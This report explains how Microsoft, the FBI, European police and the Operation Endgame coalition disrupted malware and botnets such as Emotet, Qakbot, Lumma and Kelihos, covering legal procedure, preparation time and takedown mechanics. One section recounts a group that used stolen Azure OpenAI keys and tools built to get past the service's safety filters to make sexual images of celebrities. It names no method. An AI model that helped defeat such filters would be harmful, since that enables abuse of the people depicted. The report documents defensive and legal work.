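The civil order was one part of a larger operation. The Justice Department obtained its own warrants, as Faegre Drinker's *The Lumma Seizure* describes, and seized the control panel subscribers used to run their attacks. Europol's cybercrime center and its Japanese counterpart suspended Lumma's infrastructure in their own jurisdictions. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 of the domains to its sinkholes. The partners announced the operation on 21 May, eight days after Microsoft filed. They could hardly have acted so quickly without planning it together beforehand.

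Lumma came back in less than a year, and possibly much sooner. Malpedia, a reference site on malware, records that Microsoft began tracking a criminal service called Fox Tempest in September 2025 and saw customers use it to distribute Lumma. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) still listed Lumma among the malware that a ransomware group had deployed in recent attacks. Microsoft describes its action against Lumma as ongoing and has added the malware to a program that speeds up the removal of new domains. At the time of the seizure, it also hoped for a court monitor because it expected the operators to rebuild.

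### The suits of 2026

Microsoft sued more often in 2026, mostly targeting services that criminals rent from one another. In January it acted against RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers for as little as $24 a month. The host was a British company, so Microsoft obtained court orders in both Britain and Florida. Computer Weekly called the British case Microsoft's first major legal action outside the United States. Because Microsoft sued in the host's own country, it did not have to wait for a treaty request between governments.

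On 4 March the company announced the seizure of 330 domains from Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that got around two-step logins (Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026)). By the end of June the volume of Tycoon messages had fallen by 92%, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). This is one of the better results on record, though Microsoft measured it itself. Tycoon's share of the phishing pages that hide behind a CAPTCHA test also fell, from 41% in March to 12% in June, so other services supplied a larger share of them, and some of Tycoon's customers may have switched.

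Fox Tempest sold a way to make malware look like trustworthy software. Its operators used more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts to obtain genuine code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to check that a program comes from a known publisher. They then charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their files. Hoodline's *Microsoft torches Fox Tempest ring that put ransomware in disguise* (2026) reports that a New York judge signed the restraining order on 8 May. Microsoft made the case public on 19 May, after seizing the group's website and taking hundreds of its virtual machines offline. By then, Fox Tempest was already trying to move its customers to another signing service. Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* describes the injunction that followed on 22 May. The court found that Microsoft would probably win and that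 the scheme threatened irreparable harm to the company, its customers and the public. It also noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 without stopping the group, which helped to show why a court order was necessary.

Microsoft used AI to shorten part of its preparation for the Amadey and StealC case. Investigators asked its Copilot assistant about the malware's code and, by the company's account, got answers in minutes that would otherwise have taken hours or days. They found that Amadey and StealC shared infrastructure, so Microsoft could treat them as one conspiracy in a single suit. Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in praising it, but the time saving is plausible for reading code, which is only one part of preparing a case.

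In September Microsoft seized websites and disabled domains belonging to EvilTokens, whose customers used AI to search stolen mailboxes and prepare frauds. The service was linked to 12,000 compromised inboxes, according to CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes*. On 14 October Microsoft announced an order against three phishing platforms, YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, which had sent Microsoft customers more than 750 million messages since January. That investigation began in 2025, when Japanese police noticed campaigns aimed at people in Japan, according to Greig's *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (2026). Preparation therefore took at least nine months, far longer than judges took to approve any of the suits whose filing and approval dates are known.

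### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

In December 2024 Microsoft used the same procedure against people who were abusing an AI model, apparently for the first time. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where each customer has a secret key. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to generate illicit content. The keys were stolen. The group behind the scheme, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had built tools to get around the service's safety filters and supplied those tools to others. They used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

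Microsoft sued ten John Does under seal in Virginia, about five months after the discovery. It alleged computer fraud, racketeering and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. The restraining order allowed Microsoft to seize one domain and redirect its traffic to a sinkhole. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the company also secured early access to records and the preservation of evidence at the places that hosted the group's infrastructure. A code repository on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also went offline.

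Microsoft ran the service, so it could cancel a stolen key without a court order and cut off access to the model. It needed the court only for what other companies controlled, such as the group's domain name and the records that might identify its members. If the group had been running its own copy of a model on rented servers, Microsoft would have had no key to cancel. It would have had to find the hosting companies and get an order that bound them.

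The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025. On 27 February Microsoft filed an amended complaint that replaced some of the John Does with named developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The amended complaint named four people and still listed seven other defendants only as Does. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft credits the first filing with helping it learn how the group worked. Microsoft took about seven months after discovering the abuse to name anyone responsible.

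## The Emotet takedown of 2021

Microsoft's court orders work mainly by taking domain names away from criminals. That would not have stopped Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, who installed ransomware or password-stealing malware. Emotet's infrastructure relied entirely on numerical IP addresses and changed constantly, according to *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by a prosecutor from the Frankfurt cybercrime unit that ran the German case. On 26 January 2021, police in eight countries jointly took over the control servers and used them to cut the operators off.

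### Three investigations

The FBI's investigation began with a North Carolina school district, which quickly called the local FBI office when Emotet disabled its network for about two weeks in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. German investigators started in August 2018, according to a police statement reported in BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). The Dutch police opened their case in July 2019 after a warning from the American authorities, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, which interviewed two of the officers.

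Preparation therefore took about 18 months in the Netherlands, 29 months in Germany and probably more than three years in the United States. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) described a two-year investigation. It isn't clear how much of that time went into planning the takedown itself.

The German investigators' first lead was a server in Brazil that distributed malware connected with Emotet and whose log files anyone could read. Bertram said that the logs pointed to a machine in Germany, which the police put under surveillance, but this yielded no useful leads. Officers at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) also analyzed the malware and found other servers to wiretap. These led them to more servers elsewhere in Europe, and they obtained data from those through legal assistance requests.

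The Dutch had wiretaps of their own. They also exchanged technical details with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet and signed confidentiality agreements with the police. Security companies shared what they learned from decoy computers they had let Emotet infect. By April 2020 the investigators understood the network very well. Its hundreds of servers were divided among three botnets, each with its own victims and encryption keys.

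The servers were arranged in three tiers. The clearest description is by an FBI agent, Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*:

- **Tier 1** consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the intrusion. Each infected computer carried a list of dozens of their addresses.
- **Tier 2** consisted of servers that the operators rented. Like Tier 1, they mainly passed encrypted traffic along.
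- **Tier 3**, also rented, held the control panels from which the operators sent instructions.

Seizing the Tier 1 servers would have achieved little, since the operators could hack more websites and send out a new list. The police had to reach the servers behind Tier 1.

During the long preparation, the Dutch police could see which companies Emotet had infected, often some time before ransomware followed, but warning them might reveal the investigation. The police decided to warn companies as quickly as possible, through covert channels.

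### The Dutch hacking power

Until September 2020, two of the three main control servers were in Russia, and the Dutch could only observe them through wiretaps. Then the operators moved both to the Netherlands. Computable calls this a crucial mistake, because a Dutch law in force since 2019 allows the police to break into computers secretly, but only on Dutch territory. The crime under investigation must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under article 126nba of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, a public prosecutor orders the break-in after an investigating judge authorizes it.

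Dozens of police specialists worked on the break-in at night, when the operators were less active. Once inside, they could watch the operators start new campaigns and see which servers kept the botnet running. The takedown came about four months after the move, so the approval and the break-in together took no longer than that.

The investigators were lucky here. They had spent more than a year mapping Emotet without a way to take over its main servers, and a request to Russia would probably have failed. Computable notes that even ordinary requests for legal assistance often take a long time, if the other country acts on them at all.

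### One day in eight countries

The table shows who had to approve the main steps. Police in France, Britain and Canada also seized servers.

| Country | Step | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Break into two control servers | A prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorization |
| Germany | Seize 17 servers and redirect infected computers | A court, at the request of the Frankfurt prosecutors |
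| Ukraine | Search the premises of a suspect and two witnesses; seize servers | Ukrainian authorities, at Germany's request |
| Lithuania | Seize servers | Lithuanian authorities, at Germany's request |
| United States | Change the malware on American computers | A federal magistrate judge |

The Frankfurt prosecutors obtained what Bertram called a "hybrid" order, which combined a seizure with the use of technical tools. It also covered systems the police had not yet discovered, which was useful because the network's addresses kept changing.

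The prosecutors wrote their requests to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania with colleagues in those countries, because each country's law limited what its police could do. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also organized regular conferences. Most of the negotiation therefore took place before anyone sent a formal request, which probably helped every country be ready on the same day.

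The Dutch police, quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), considered simultaneous action necessary to dismantle the network and prevent the operators from rebuilding it. If the police had missed a control server, the operators could have used it to send infected computers a new list of servers before those computers downloaded the file that cut them off. In Ukraine, the police took control of the infrastructure directly from one of the suspected operators.

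The operation took about 700 control servers offline, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, as cited in WeLiveSecurity (2021). A Swiss specialist who tracks botnet servers counted only 98 active Emotet servers before 25 January and 20 on 27 January. Some of those 20 may already have been under police control.

### The replacement file

The police then used Emotet's own update system to take over the infected computers. Newman described how it worked:

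1. About every fifteen minutes, an infected computer tried to contact the Tier 1 servers on its list.
2. On a server in their own country, foreign police had replaced the Emotet malware with a file they had written. The infected computer downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update.
3. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the operators' list of servers with a list of police servers.
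4. From then on the computer contacted the police servers. They recorded its IP address and routing information so that the authorities could notify the owner, but they collected no content and passed nothing on.

A computer had to receive this file only once, whereas the Coreflood stop command had to be sent again after every restart. The file did not remove ransomware or other malware that criminals had already installed through Emotet.

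Newman did not name the foreign police force. The Dutch police said the update was on servers in the Netherlands. But Hasherezade and Segura, who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, cited a press report that the force was the BKA. Both accounts could be right, since Computable reports that the Dutch and the Germans built the new infrastructure together. The BKA may have supplied a file that the Dutch then put in place.

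### Four warrants for one file

Newman's affidavit supported the fourth American warrant for the operation. The third had expired on Friday 19 February 2021. Newman swore to the affidavit by telephone on Monday 22 February, and Magistrate Judge L. Patrick Auld in North Carolina issued the warrant the same day. It allowed two more weeks of distribution, at any hour.

The FBI was not sure it needed a warrant. Foreign police had placed the file, and the constitutional limits on searches generally do not bind them. But the limits would have applied if a court had decided that the foreign police and the FBI were acting as a "joint venture", which it might have done. Newman therefore requested the warrant "out of an abundance of caution".

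By 19 February, about 2,000 computers in the United States had received the file, about 4% of the more than 45,000 that had appeared infected. The larger figure covered infections seen at any time since April 2020, and many of those computers had probably been switched off or cleaned, or had changed addresses. Computers that check in every fifteen minutes should mostly have collected the file early if they were still active, so the warrants were probably not the reason the share was so low. Worldwide, police redirected more than 50,000 systems, about 3% of the 1.6 million that had appeared infected.

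Still, the 14-day limit suited this method poorly because the police could not choose when a computer would collect the file. The FBI had to keep returning to court for permission to do the same thing. Distribution under the first three warrants lasted only about 24 days, less than two full 14-day terms, so the FBI must have either obtained the first warrant well before the takedown or replaced one before it ran out.

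The weekend without a warrant probably made no practical difference. The file was on a foreign server, and Newman did not mention any pause in its distribution. If the server had belonged to the FBI, the agents would have had to stop sending the file to American computers for three days or risk an unlawful search. The German order avoided part of this problem because it provided for newly discovered systems.

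### Removal in April and return in November

The police file also contained a timer that triggered Emotet's removal at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. Researchers had first expected the removal on 25 March because the code numbered the months from zero, so April appeared as month 3. The BKA led the removal and Europol was not involved, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

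The "uninstall" stopped Emotet and deleted the settings that started it automatically, but it failed to move the malware's file. Bertram confirmed that the operators' file stayed in quarantine on each computer.

When SearchSecurity asked why the removal had taken three months, the BKA referred to its January statement. Emotet was no longer dangerous after the takedown, but police could still identify infected computers because the malware contacted their servers. Investigators wanted this evidence, and owners needed to be told so that they could look for other malware. The delay makes sense because an immediate uninstall would have hidden many victims who still had a more serious infection. The FBI later used its own uninstall file against Qakbot.

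Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown, when researchers saw another botnet, Trickbot, installing a new version of Emotet on computers that Trickbot already controlled. Emotet's operators had to build a new botnet because the police had cut them off from the old one. It helped that Trickbot was still running after Microsoft and the US military had tried to disrupt it in October 2020, and that most of Emotet's core group were probably beyond the reach of the police. Krebs on Security reported that the group was widely believed to operate from Russia.

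### Could German police change software on other people's computers?

*Emotet-Takedown*, a commentary on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, called the operation a great success but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the measures needed legal review. The operation led to two disputes, one about German law and one about computers abroad.

The BKA treated the operation as part of a criminal investigation, in which German law lets police seize evidence. The prosecutors also relied on an ancillary power, meaning one implied by a power that the law grants expressly. This legal argument fits the redirection fairly well, because the redirection showed the police who the victims were. It is much harder to apply to the uninstall, which ended that flow of evidence, was meant to prevent further harm, and changed computers that belonged to victims, not suspects.

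The BKA kept using the method anyway. Its president, Holger Münch, said disabling criminals' infrastructure had become a regular tool since Emotet, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. The BKA gained an explicit power only in November 2026. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that lets federal police forces ban the operation of dangerous computer systems, redirect traffic, and read, delete or change data, as *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reported. The upper house then approved it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

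The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would require one of these forces, the Federal Police, to get a court's authorization before any intrusion into a private computer that would let them collect data without the owner's consent. In urgent cases, senior police officials could give the order themselves, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. The application would have to identify the connection or device, which could be difficult when a botnet's victims are still unknown.

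The dispute about computers abroad is harder to settle, because international law generally forbids police to act on another country's territory without its consent. The police designed a file to change software on infected computers in other countries. A defender of the operation could say that the police never broke into those computers, because they left the file on a server and the computers fetched it, but this distinction is weak because the police intended the result.

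A judge had issued warrants for the American computers, but Newman's affidavit covered only the change of keys and servers and did not mention the timer, so it is doubtful that the warrants authorized the uninstall. The eight governments in the operation had presumably agreed to the uninstall, but Emotet had victims in many other countries, and a German statute is no substitute for those countries' consent. Wilde and Landi suggest that democracies develop shared criteria to simplify and standardize consent to such operations, which would let governments settle some of these questions before the next takedown.

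## Qakbot and Operation Endgame

In August 2023 the FBI led a takedown of Qakbot, a botnet whose operators sold ransomware groups access to infected computers. The method was much like the one used against Emotet, with infected computers again downloading a file that investigators had written. Nine months later, police in Europe and North America launched Operation Endgame, a coalition that stays together from one takedown to the next. Its record helps show whether police can prepare faster when they don't have to find new partners for every case.

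### At least 15 months of preparation

The FBI's preparation for the Qakbot takedown took at least 15 months, from undercover work in May 2022 to the application for its main warrant in August 2023. The public court papers do not give the date on which the FBI gained access to Qakbot's systems, and they redact parts of the description of its methods. The FBI's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable* (2023), a request to seize the operators' cryptocurrency, describes the undercover work. An informant was in contact with "admin", who wanted a phone number for a Chicago law firm that ransomware had hit and paid $150 for it from a cryptocurrency address that the FBI linked to Qakbot. The number led to an undercover agent posing as the firm's owner, who recorded the extortionists' calls.

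At some point the FBI also gained access to computers that Qakbot's administrators used. Payment records on one of them run from October 2021 to April 2023, so the FBI was still collecting data in April 2023 or started later. By June 2023 somebody had checked whether servers found through those computers were still running, according to the FBI's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023). The FBI therefore probably had access at least two months before the warrant. It may have had access much earlier, because its count of infected computers starts in September 2022, but it could also have taken the older data from the operators' own logs.

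Qakbot kept doing harm during this time. In February 2023, ransomware hit a company whose network Qakbot had infected. The company paid about $3 million and reported losses of more than $10 million. We don't know whether the FBI could have prevented that attack, but longer preparation leaves more time for such attacks.

### How the FBI took over the network

The U.S. Department of Justice's (2023) application for the main warrant describes three tiers of servers, as in Emotet. The Tier 1 servers were victims' computers, some of them in the United States, on which the operators had installed an extra "supernode" module that passed messages along. The operators rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers, which were all outside the United States. Each infected computer had a list of 10 to 20 Tier 1 servers and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

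The FBI planned to take over the network from the bottom:

1. It would identify the current Tier 1 servers.
2. An FBI computer would contact each of them, using Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys, and tell it to replace the supernode module with one the FBI had written. The new module had a different key, so the administrators could no longer communicate with that server.
3. The FBI would then tell the Tier 1 servers to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of to Tier 2.
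4. When an infected computer next checked in, the FBI server would tell it to download an uninstaller, which cut it off from the botnet.

This plan depended less on foreign help than the Emotet operation did. The FBI did not need another country's police to put a file on a server, and it could cut off the Tier 3 server without seizing it. Infected computers also checked in so often that almost any that was switched on could receive the uninstaller within minutes.

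The FBI had tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not affect other software on the victims' computers. The application does not mention how long the tests took. The tests were necessary because a faulty file could have damaged hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not consented. As in the Emotet case, the uninstaller left other malware in place, and the FBI server recorded only what the authorities needed to notify victims.

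The legal basis was clearer than for the removal of Emotet, at least in the United States, because the affidavit described the uninstaller openly. But the FBI also intended the uninstaller to reach computers abroad, which the warrant did not cover. Only around 200,000 of the roughly 700,000 infected computers appeared to be in the United States.

### From warrant to announcement

An agent swore to the affidavit by telephone on Monday 21 August 2023. *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2023) records that the judge issued the warrant at 11:40 that morning, so approval took less than a day. The warrant was valid for the usual 14 days and allowed agents to search at any hour and to delay notifying the computers' owners.

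Two days later the FBI applied for linked warrants. One set would require four American hosting companies to hand over complete copies of eight servers that Qakbot's administrators used for other parts of their business. One of these servers ran 12 virtual computers with various antivirus programs, apparently to check whether the administrators' malware would escape detection. Another seemed to hold 333 gigabytes of data taken from a victim's email server. The companies would have ten days to deliver the copies and could not tell their customers about the warrant for up to a year.

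The cryptocurrency warrant covered 20 wallets. The FBI asked to execute it at any time of day because its staff could do so online without help, which suggests that they already had the keys. Criminals can move cryptocurrency in minutes. The affidavit traces payments through 11 of the administrators' addresses. The administrators had emptied five of these on 22 June, two months before the FBI applied for the warrant. It isn't clear whether the FBI knew about the addresses by then.

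The takedown began on Friday 25 August, according to HeySoCal's *DOJ takes down malware that victimized SoCal food distributor* (2023). Latvian police took down servers the same day to coincide with it, The Record reported. The FBI had legal permission to start on Monday, so it probably used the four days between the main warrant and the takedown to coordinate and get the remaining warrants.

The U.S. Justice Department announced the operation on Tuesday 29 August, while computers were still downloading the uninstaller. Its statement, *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, lists actions in the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia, and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler gave technical help, and the FBI worked closely with Eurojust.

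### What came back

New Qakbot malware appeared in phishing emails in December 2023, less than four months after the takedown. Emotet took almost ten months to return after its own takedown. The first Qakbot campaigns were small, so the operators could attack again but had not rebuilt their network of hundreds of thousands of computers.

The FBI had seized the botnet and some of the money but apparently arrested no one, though officials declined to tell The Record whether they had. In May 2025 the United States unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian whom prosecutors accuse of leading the group behind Qakbot. According to the indictment, Gallyamov and others kept attacking companies after the takedown, until at least January 2025. They allegedly flooded employees with unwanted email, then tricked them into granting access to their computers. No court has tested these allegations.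 If they are true, the group needed only a new way into its victims' networks to keep extorting them.

### A coalition that stays together

The Emotet and Qakbot operations each brought police forces together against one botnet, while Operation Endgame has no single target. In a statement carried by Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, Europol describes it as an ongoing, long-term operation against services that give ransomware groups access to their victims. Most of its early targets were droppers, which are malware used mainly to install other malware. Ransomware groups can rent another dropper if police take one down, which is a good reason to attack several at once and to keep going.

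The same organizations play similar roles each time. Europol provides analysis, traces cryptocurrency and runs a command post during the main actions. Eurojust helps prosecutors exchange information and time their actions. Companies contribute technical knowledge and notify victims. Canada, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States took part in the May 2025 phase and in both phases of 2026, so their investigators and prosecutors have had several chances to learn what each other's laws require.

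The coalition also goes after people and money. DW reported that in May 2024 the authorities arrested four people and added eight fugitives to Europe's Most Wanted list. One of the main suspects had earned nearly €70 million. According to a Europol text republished in ICT Business' *Europol Hits Malware Dropper Ecosystem*, the authorities were constantly monitoring that suspect's transactions and already had legal permission to seize the assets later. With permission obtained in advance, the authorities don't have to wait for approval during the urgent part of an operation. Such permission is easier to get for a known person's assets than for servers that nobody has found yet.

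A coalition can prepare requests for legal approval together, but national authorities must still grant them. American agents needed American warrants when they acted against Gootloader in November 2026, and Microsoft had to sue in Florida for its part of the June action.

### Five phases, May 2024 to November 2026

The table lists the main phases by the date the authorities announced the results. The 2024 figures come from Riehle (2024), *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*, and CyberScoop's *Global police operation strikes against malware infrastructure*. The May 2025 figures come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). The June 2026 figures come from Europol's statement in Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026), and the November 2026 figures come from Otto (2026),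 *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Europol also announced the November 2025 results.

| Announced | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee | Over 100 | 2,000 |
| 23 May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | Over 300 | 650 |
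| 13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| 24 June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| 12 November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

The first phase took place on 27–29 May 2024. Europol organized more than 50 coordination calls beforehand, as well as a planning "sprint" at its headquarters. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues international coalition takes malware offline* dates that agency's support for the work to 2022. Preparation for the first phase therefore seems to have taken between about one and a half and two and a half years, similar to the Dutch and German work on Emotet. (Eurojust's statement of May 2025 gives 2024 as the start of its support, perhaps because it counts from the first action.)

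Smaller actions came between the main phases. On 9 April 2025, Europol reported that a follow-up on Smokeloader had led to five detentions and interrogations and further server takedowns. This notice is listed on the same reference page as Europol's *Largest ever operation against botnets hits dropper malware ecosystem* (2024).

The second main phase, on 19–22 May 2025, overlapped with the action against Lumma. According to Eurojust, the targets included successors of malware that the authorities had already taken down. Bumblebee was targeted for the second time in a year, and Qakbot was targeted again 21 months after the FBI used its uninstaller. The US Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, which had led the Qakbot case, took part again. The authorities identified 37 suspects and obtained international arrest warrants for 20 of them. Germany placed 18 suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list. Suspects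 can still avoid arrest by staying in a country that will not hand them over.

In June 2026 the coalition acted in two steps within about two weeks, starting with SocGholish, which spread malware through hacked websites and had ties to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp. *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Network Tied to Ransomware Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the network lost more than 100 servers and domains. The operation also removed the malware from 15,000 websites, according to *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026). Cleaning the sites took away the operators' means of reaching new victims, which seizing servers alone would not have done.

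Before the later action against Amadey and StealC, Microsoft had been tracking Amadey with four security companies, while Europol and German, Dutch and Danish police were separately investigating StealC. They found the connection between the two after combining their data. Microsoft linked the malware to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, about a month before it filed its suit on 10 June. By the announcement, it had disrupted over 200 control servers and cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers. An existing coalition may have helped, because Microsoft did not have to find out which police force was working on StealC.

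### Gootloader, November 2026

Gootloader had been active since 2018, about eight years before this takedown. Its operators hacked ordinary websites built with WordPress, a common publishing program, and added pages offering fake legal documents. They manipulated search engines to rank these pages highly. People who downloaded a document infected their computers, and the operators sold ransomware groups access to those machines.

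The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers, ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and losses of about $28.8 million. These numbers are much smaller than Qakbot's, which may have made Gootloader a lower priority. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), from the Dutch police (Politie), instead attributes the delay to Gootloader's complex and frequently changing methods, and credits international cooperation with making the takedown possible.

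The authorities seized 14 servers in the Netherlands and 218 domains, and cleaned 681 websites. The Justice Department's count of more than 100 servers covers machines from which it removed the malware, including hacked WordPress sites, rather than machines it seized. Investigators also took action against the main suspect. American judges had approved the US part of the operation in advance. In its announcement, the Justice Department said that the warrants were unsealed that week, but not when they were issued or when the investigation began.

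CastleRAT, which gives attackers remote control of a computer, lost 120 servers and 39 domains in the same week, more servers than Gootloader lost. Security researchers had known about it only since 2025, so even if police started work as soon as it appeared, the takedown took them less than two years.

### More frequent actions, but not clearly faster preparation

The gaps between the five announcements were about 12, 6, 7 and 5 months, so the coalition has acted roughly twice as often since May 2025 as it did in its first year. This doesn't prove that it prepares any one case faster, because police with enough staff can work on several targets at once, spend two years on each, and still announce a result every six months.

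The coalition does not seem to be targeting more malware families a year. The May 2025 phase covered seven, after a year's wait. The three phases since then covered nine in about 18 months, or about six a year, counting StealC twice. This count is crude because it leaves out follow-up actions and gives large and minor botnets equal weight. But it suggests that phases became more frequent partly because the coalition divided the work into smaller batches.

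Smaller batches still reduce delay. When police hit seven targets together, a case that is ready early has to wait for the slowest one, and its victims continue to be harmed in the meantime. Police may accept that delay if the targets share customers or servers, since operators who see one service taken down may move or hide the others.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the coalition has shortened preparation for a new target. CastleRAT's case took under two years, somewhat less than the German work on Emotet, but Gootloader survived more than two years of Endgame. We don't know when either investigation began, and CastleRAT may have been easier to understand.

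The coalition does appear to have become faster at returning to a botnet it has already disrupted. Twenty-one months passed between Qakbot's first takedown and its Endgame phase, and 12 months passed between Bumblebee's phases. After the StealC action in June 2026, Dutch police watched continuously for new StealC servers instead of waiting for the next joint operation. By 12 November the authorities had taken down 102 more. The November total includes those servers, so some of what looks like one week's work was probably done over the previous months. Marchive (2026) also notes in *Opération Endgame* that the November action again produced data useful for further work.

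The 102 servers also show that StealC's operators kept rebuilding, even though continuous monitoring made that more expensive. The Dutch police took down 80 of the servers themselves. If most of those were in the Netherlands, as seems likely, the police did not need another government's agreement each time a new server appeared.

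## Botnets without a central server

Police could keep taking down StealC's servers because the malware depended on them. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected devices pass instructions to one another, so the network can keep working after police seize a server. To break the network, defenders have to change the information each infected device stores about the others.

### How infected computers find one another

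Each infected computer keeps a peer list of other infected computers' addresses. Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, stole passwords and installed ransomware, used these lists. About 10% of its computers had public internet addresses and could accept incoming connections, according to an FBI agent's *Application for a Search Warrant* (Peterson, 2017). The other 90% were behind home or office routers, so other computers couldn't contact them first. They regularly contacted one of the public computers to collect orders and exchange peer lists. Each computer then added the new addresses to its own list, which could hold up to 3,000.

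If police seize one of the public computers, the others still have thousands of addresses to try. Some botnets also have ordinary servers behind the peers. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* describes Kelihos as a network with several tiers that announced its control servers' addresses to every peer. An operator who lost one of these servers could announce another.

Defenders therefore attack the peer lists:

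1. They reverse-engineer the malware to learn how infected computers recognize and answer one another.
2. They set up computers that follow the same rules and connect them to the botnet's public computers.
3. They send out peer lists that contain their own addresses, and get the real ones removed.
4. They wait for the computers behind routers to check in and pick up the new lists. Eventually each computer can reach only the defenders' sinkholes.
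5. They block any fallback through which the operators could send out a fresh list.

Operators cannot easily keep defenders out, because every infected computer must be able to join the network, and defenders can extract whatever is needed to join from a copy of the malware. Orders are harder to fake if the operator digitally signs them, as Conficker's author did, so defenders can often isolate infected computers but not clean them.

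### GameOver Zeus, May 2014

GameOver Zeus stole bank passwords and spread the ransomware Cryptolocker. Security researchers tried to take over the botnet at least twice before 2014, but its operators regained control each time.

According to the security company CrowdStrike, the successful operation had three parts. The defenders spread a peer list that kept the operators from introducing new peers. They also reverse-engineered the domain-generation algorithm that isolated computers used as a fallback to reconnect, and sinkholed two large lists of future domains, one for Russia's .ru and one for the other endings. Finally, they disrupted the operators' servers so that the operators could not respond in the first few hours. All three had to happen together. If the defenders had changed only the peer lists, the operators could have recovered the cut-off computers through one of the generated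 domains.

A federal court in Pittsburgh granted a civil restraining order in late May 2014, and the takedown began within days. The government used the civil route, as it had against Coreflood, because Rule 41 had not yet been amended. The order could not bind the Russian registry, so the defenders needed another way to block the .ru names. The date probably depended on the engineering work, since the earlier attempts had failed for technical reasons and the court acted quickly once asked.

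### Kelihos, April 2017

Kelihos was the first botnet that the FBI disrupted under the amended Rule 41. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies its operator, Peter Levashov, as also the main figure behind Waledac, which Microsoft had already disrupted in 2010. Dell SecureWorks had helped to sinkhole an earlier version of Kelihos and found that its peers formed almost a single cluster, which helps defenders because a false peer list can spread through the whole network.

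The FBI's preparation took at least 18 months. Peterson downloaded a copy of the malware in September 2015 and examined a victim's computer in Alaska in April 2016. Foreign police supplied live data from two of the botnet's servers. CrowdStrike describes an FBI-led operation that lasted several years.

On 5 April 2017 the FBI obtained a remote-search warrant, which let it send false peer lists to infected computers. The same day, it obtained a 60-day order that let it record the computers' addresses, and a civil restraining order that required American registries to redirect the "Golden Parachute" domains. Kelihos computers contacted these domains for a new peer list when they could reach no peers. There were at least three of the domains, all written into the malware, so the FBI did not have to predict thousands of names. The operation began on 6 April, and police in Spain arrested Levashov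 on about 7 April. A court replaced the restraining order with an injunction on 12 April.

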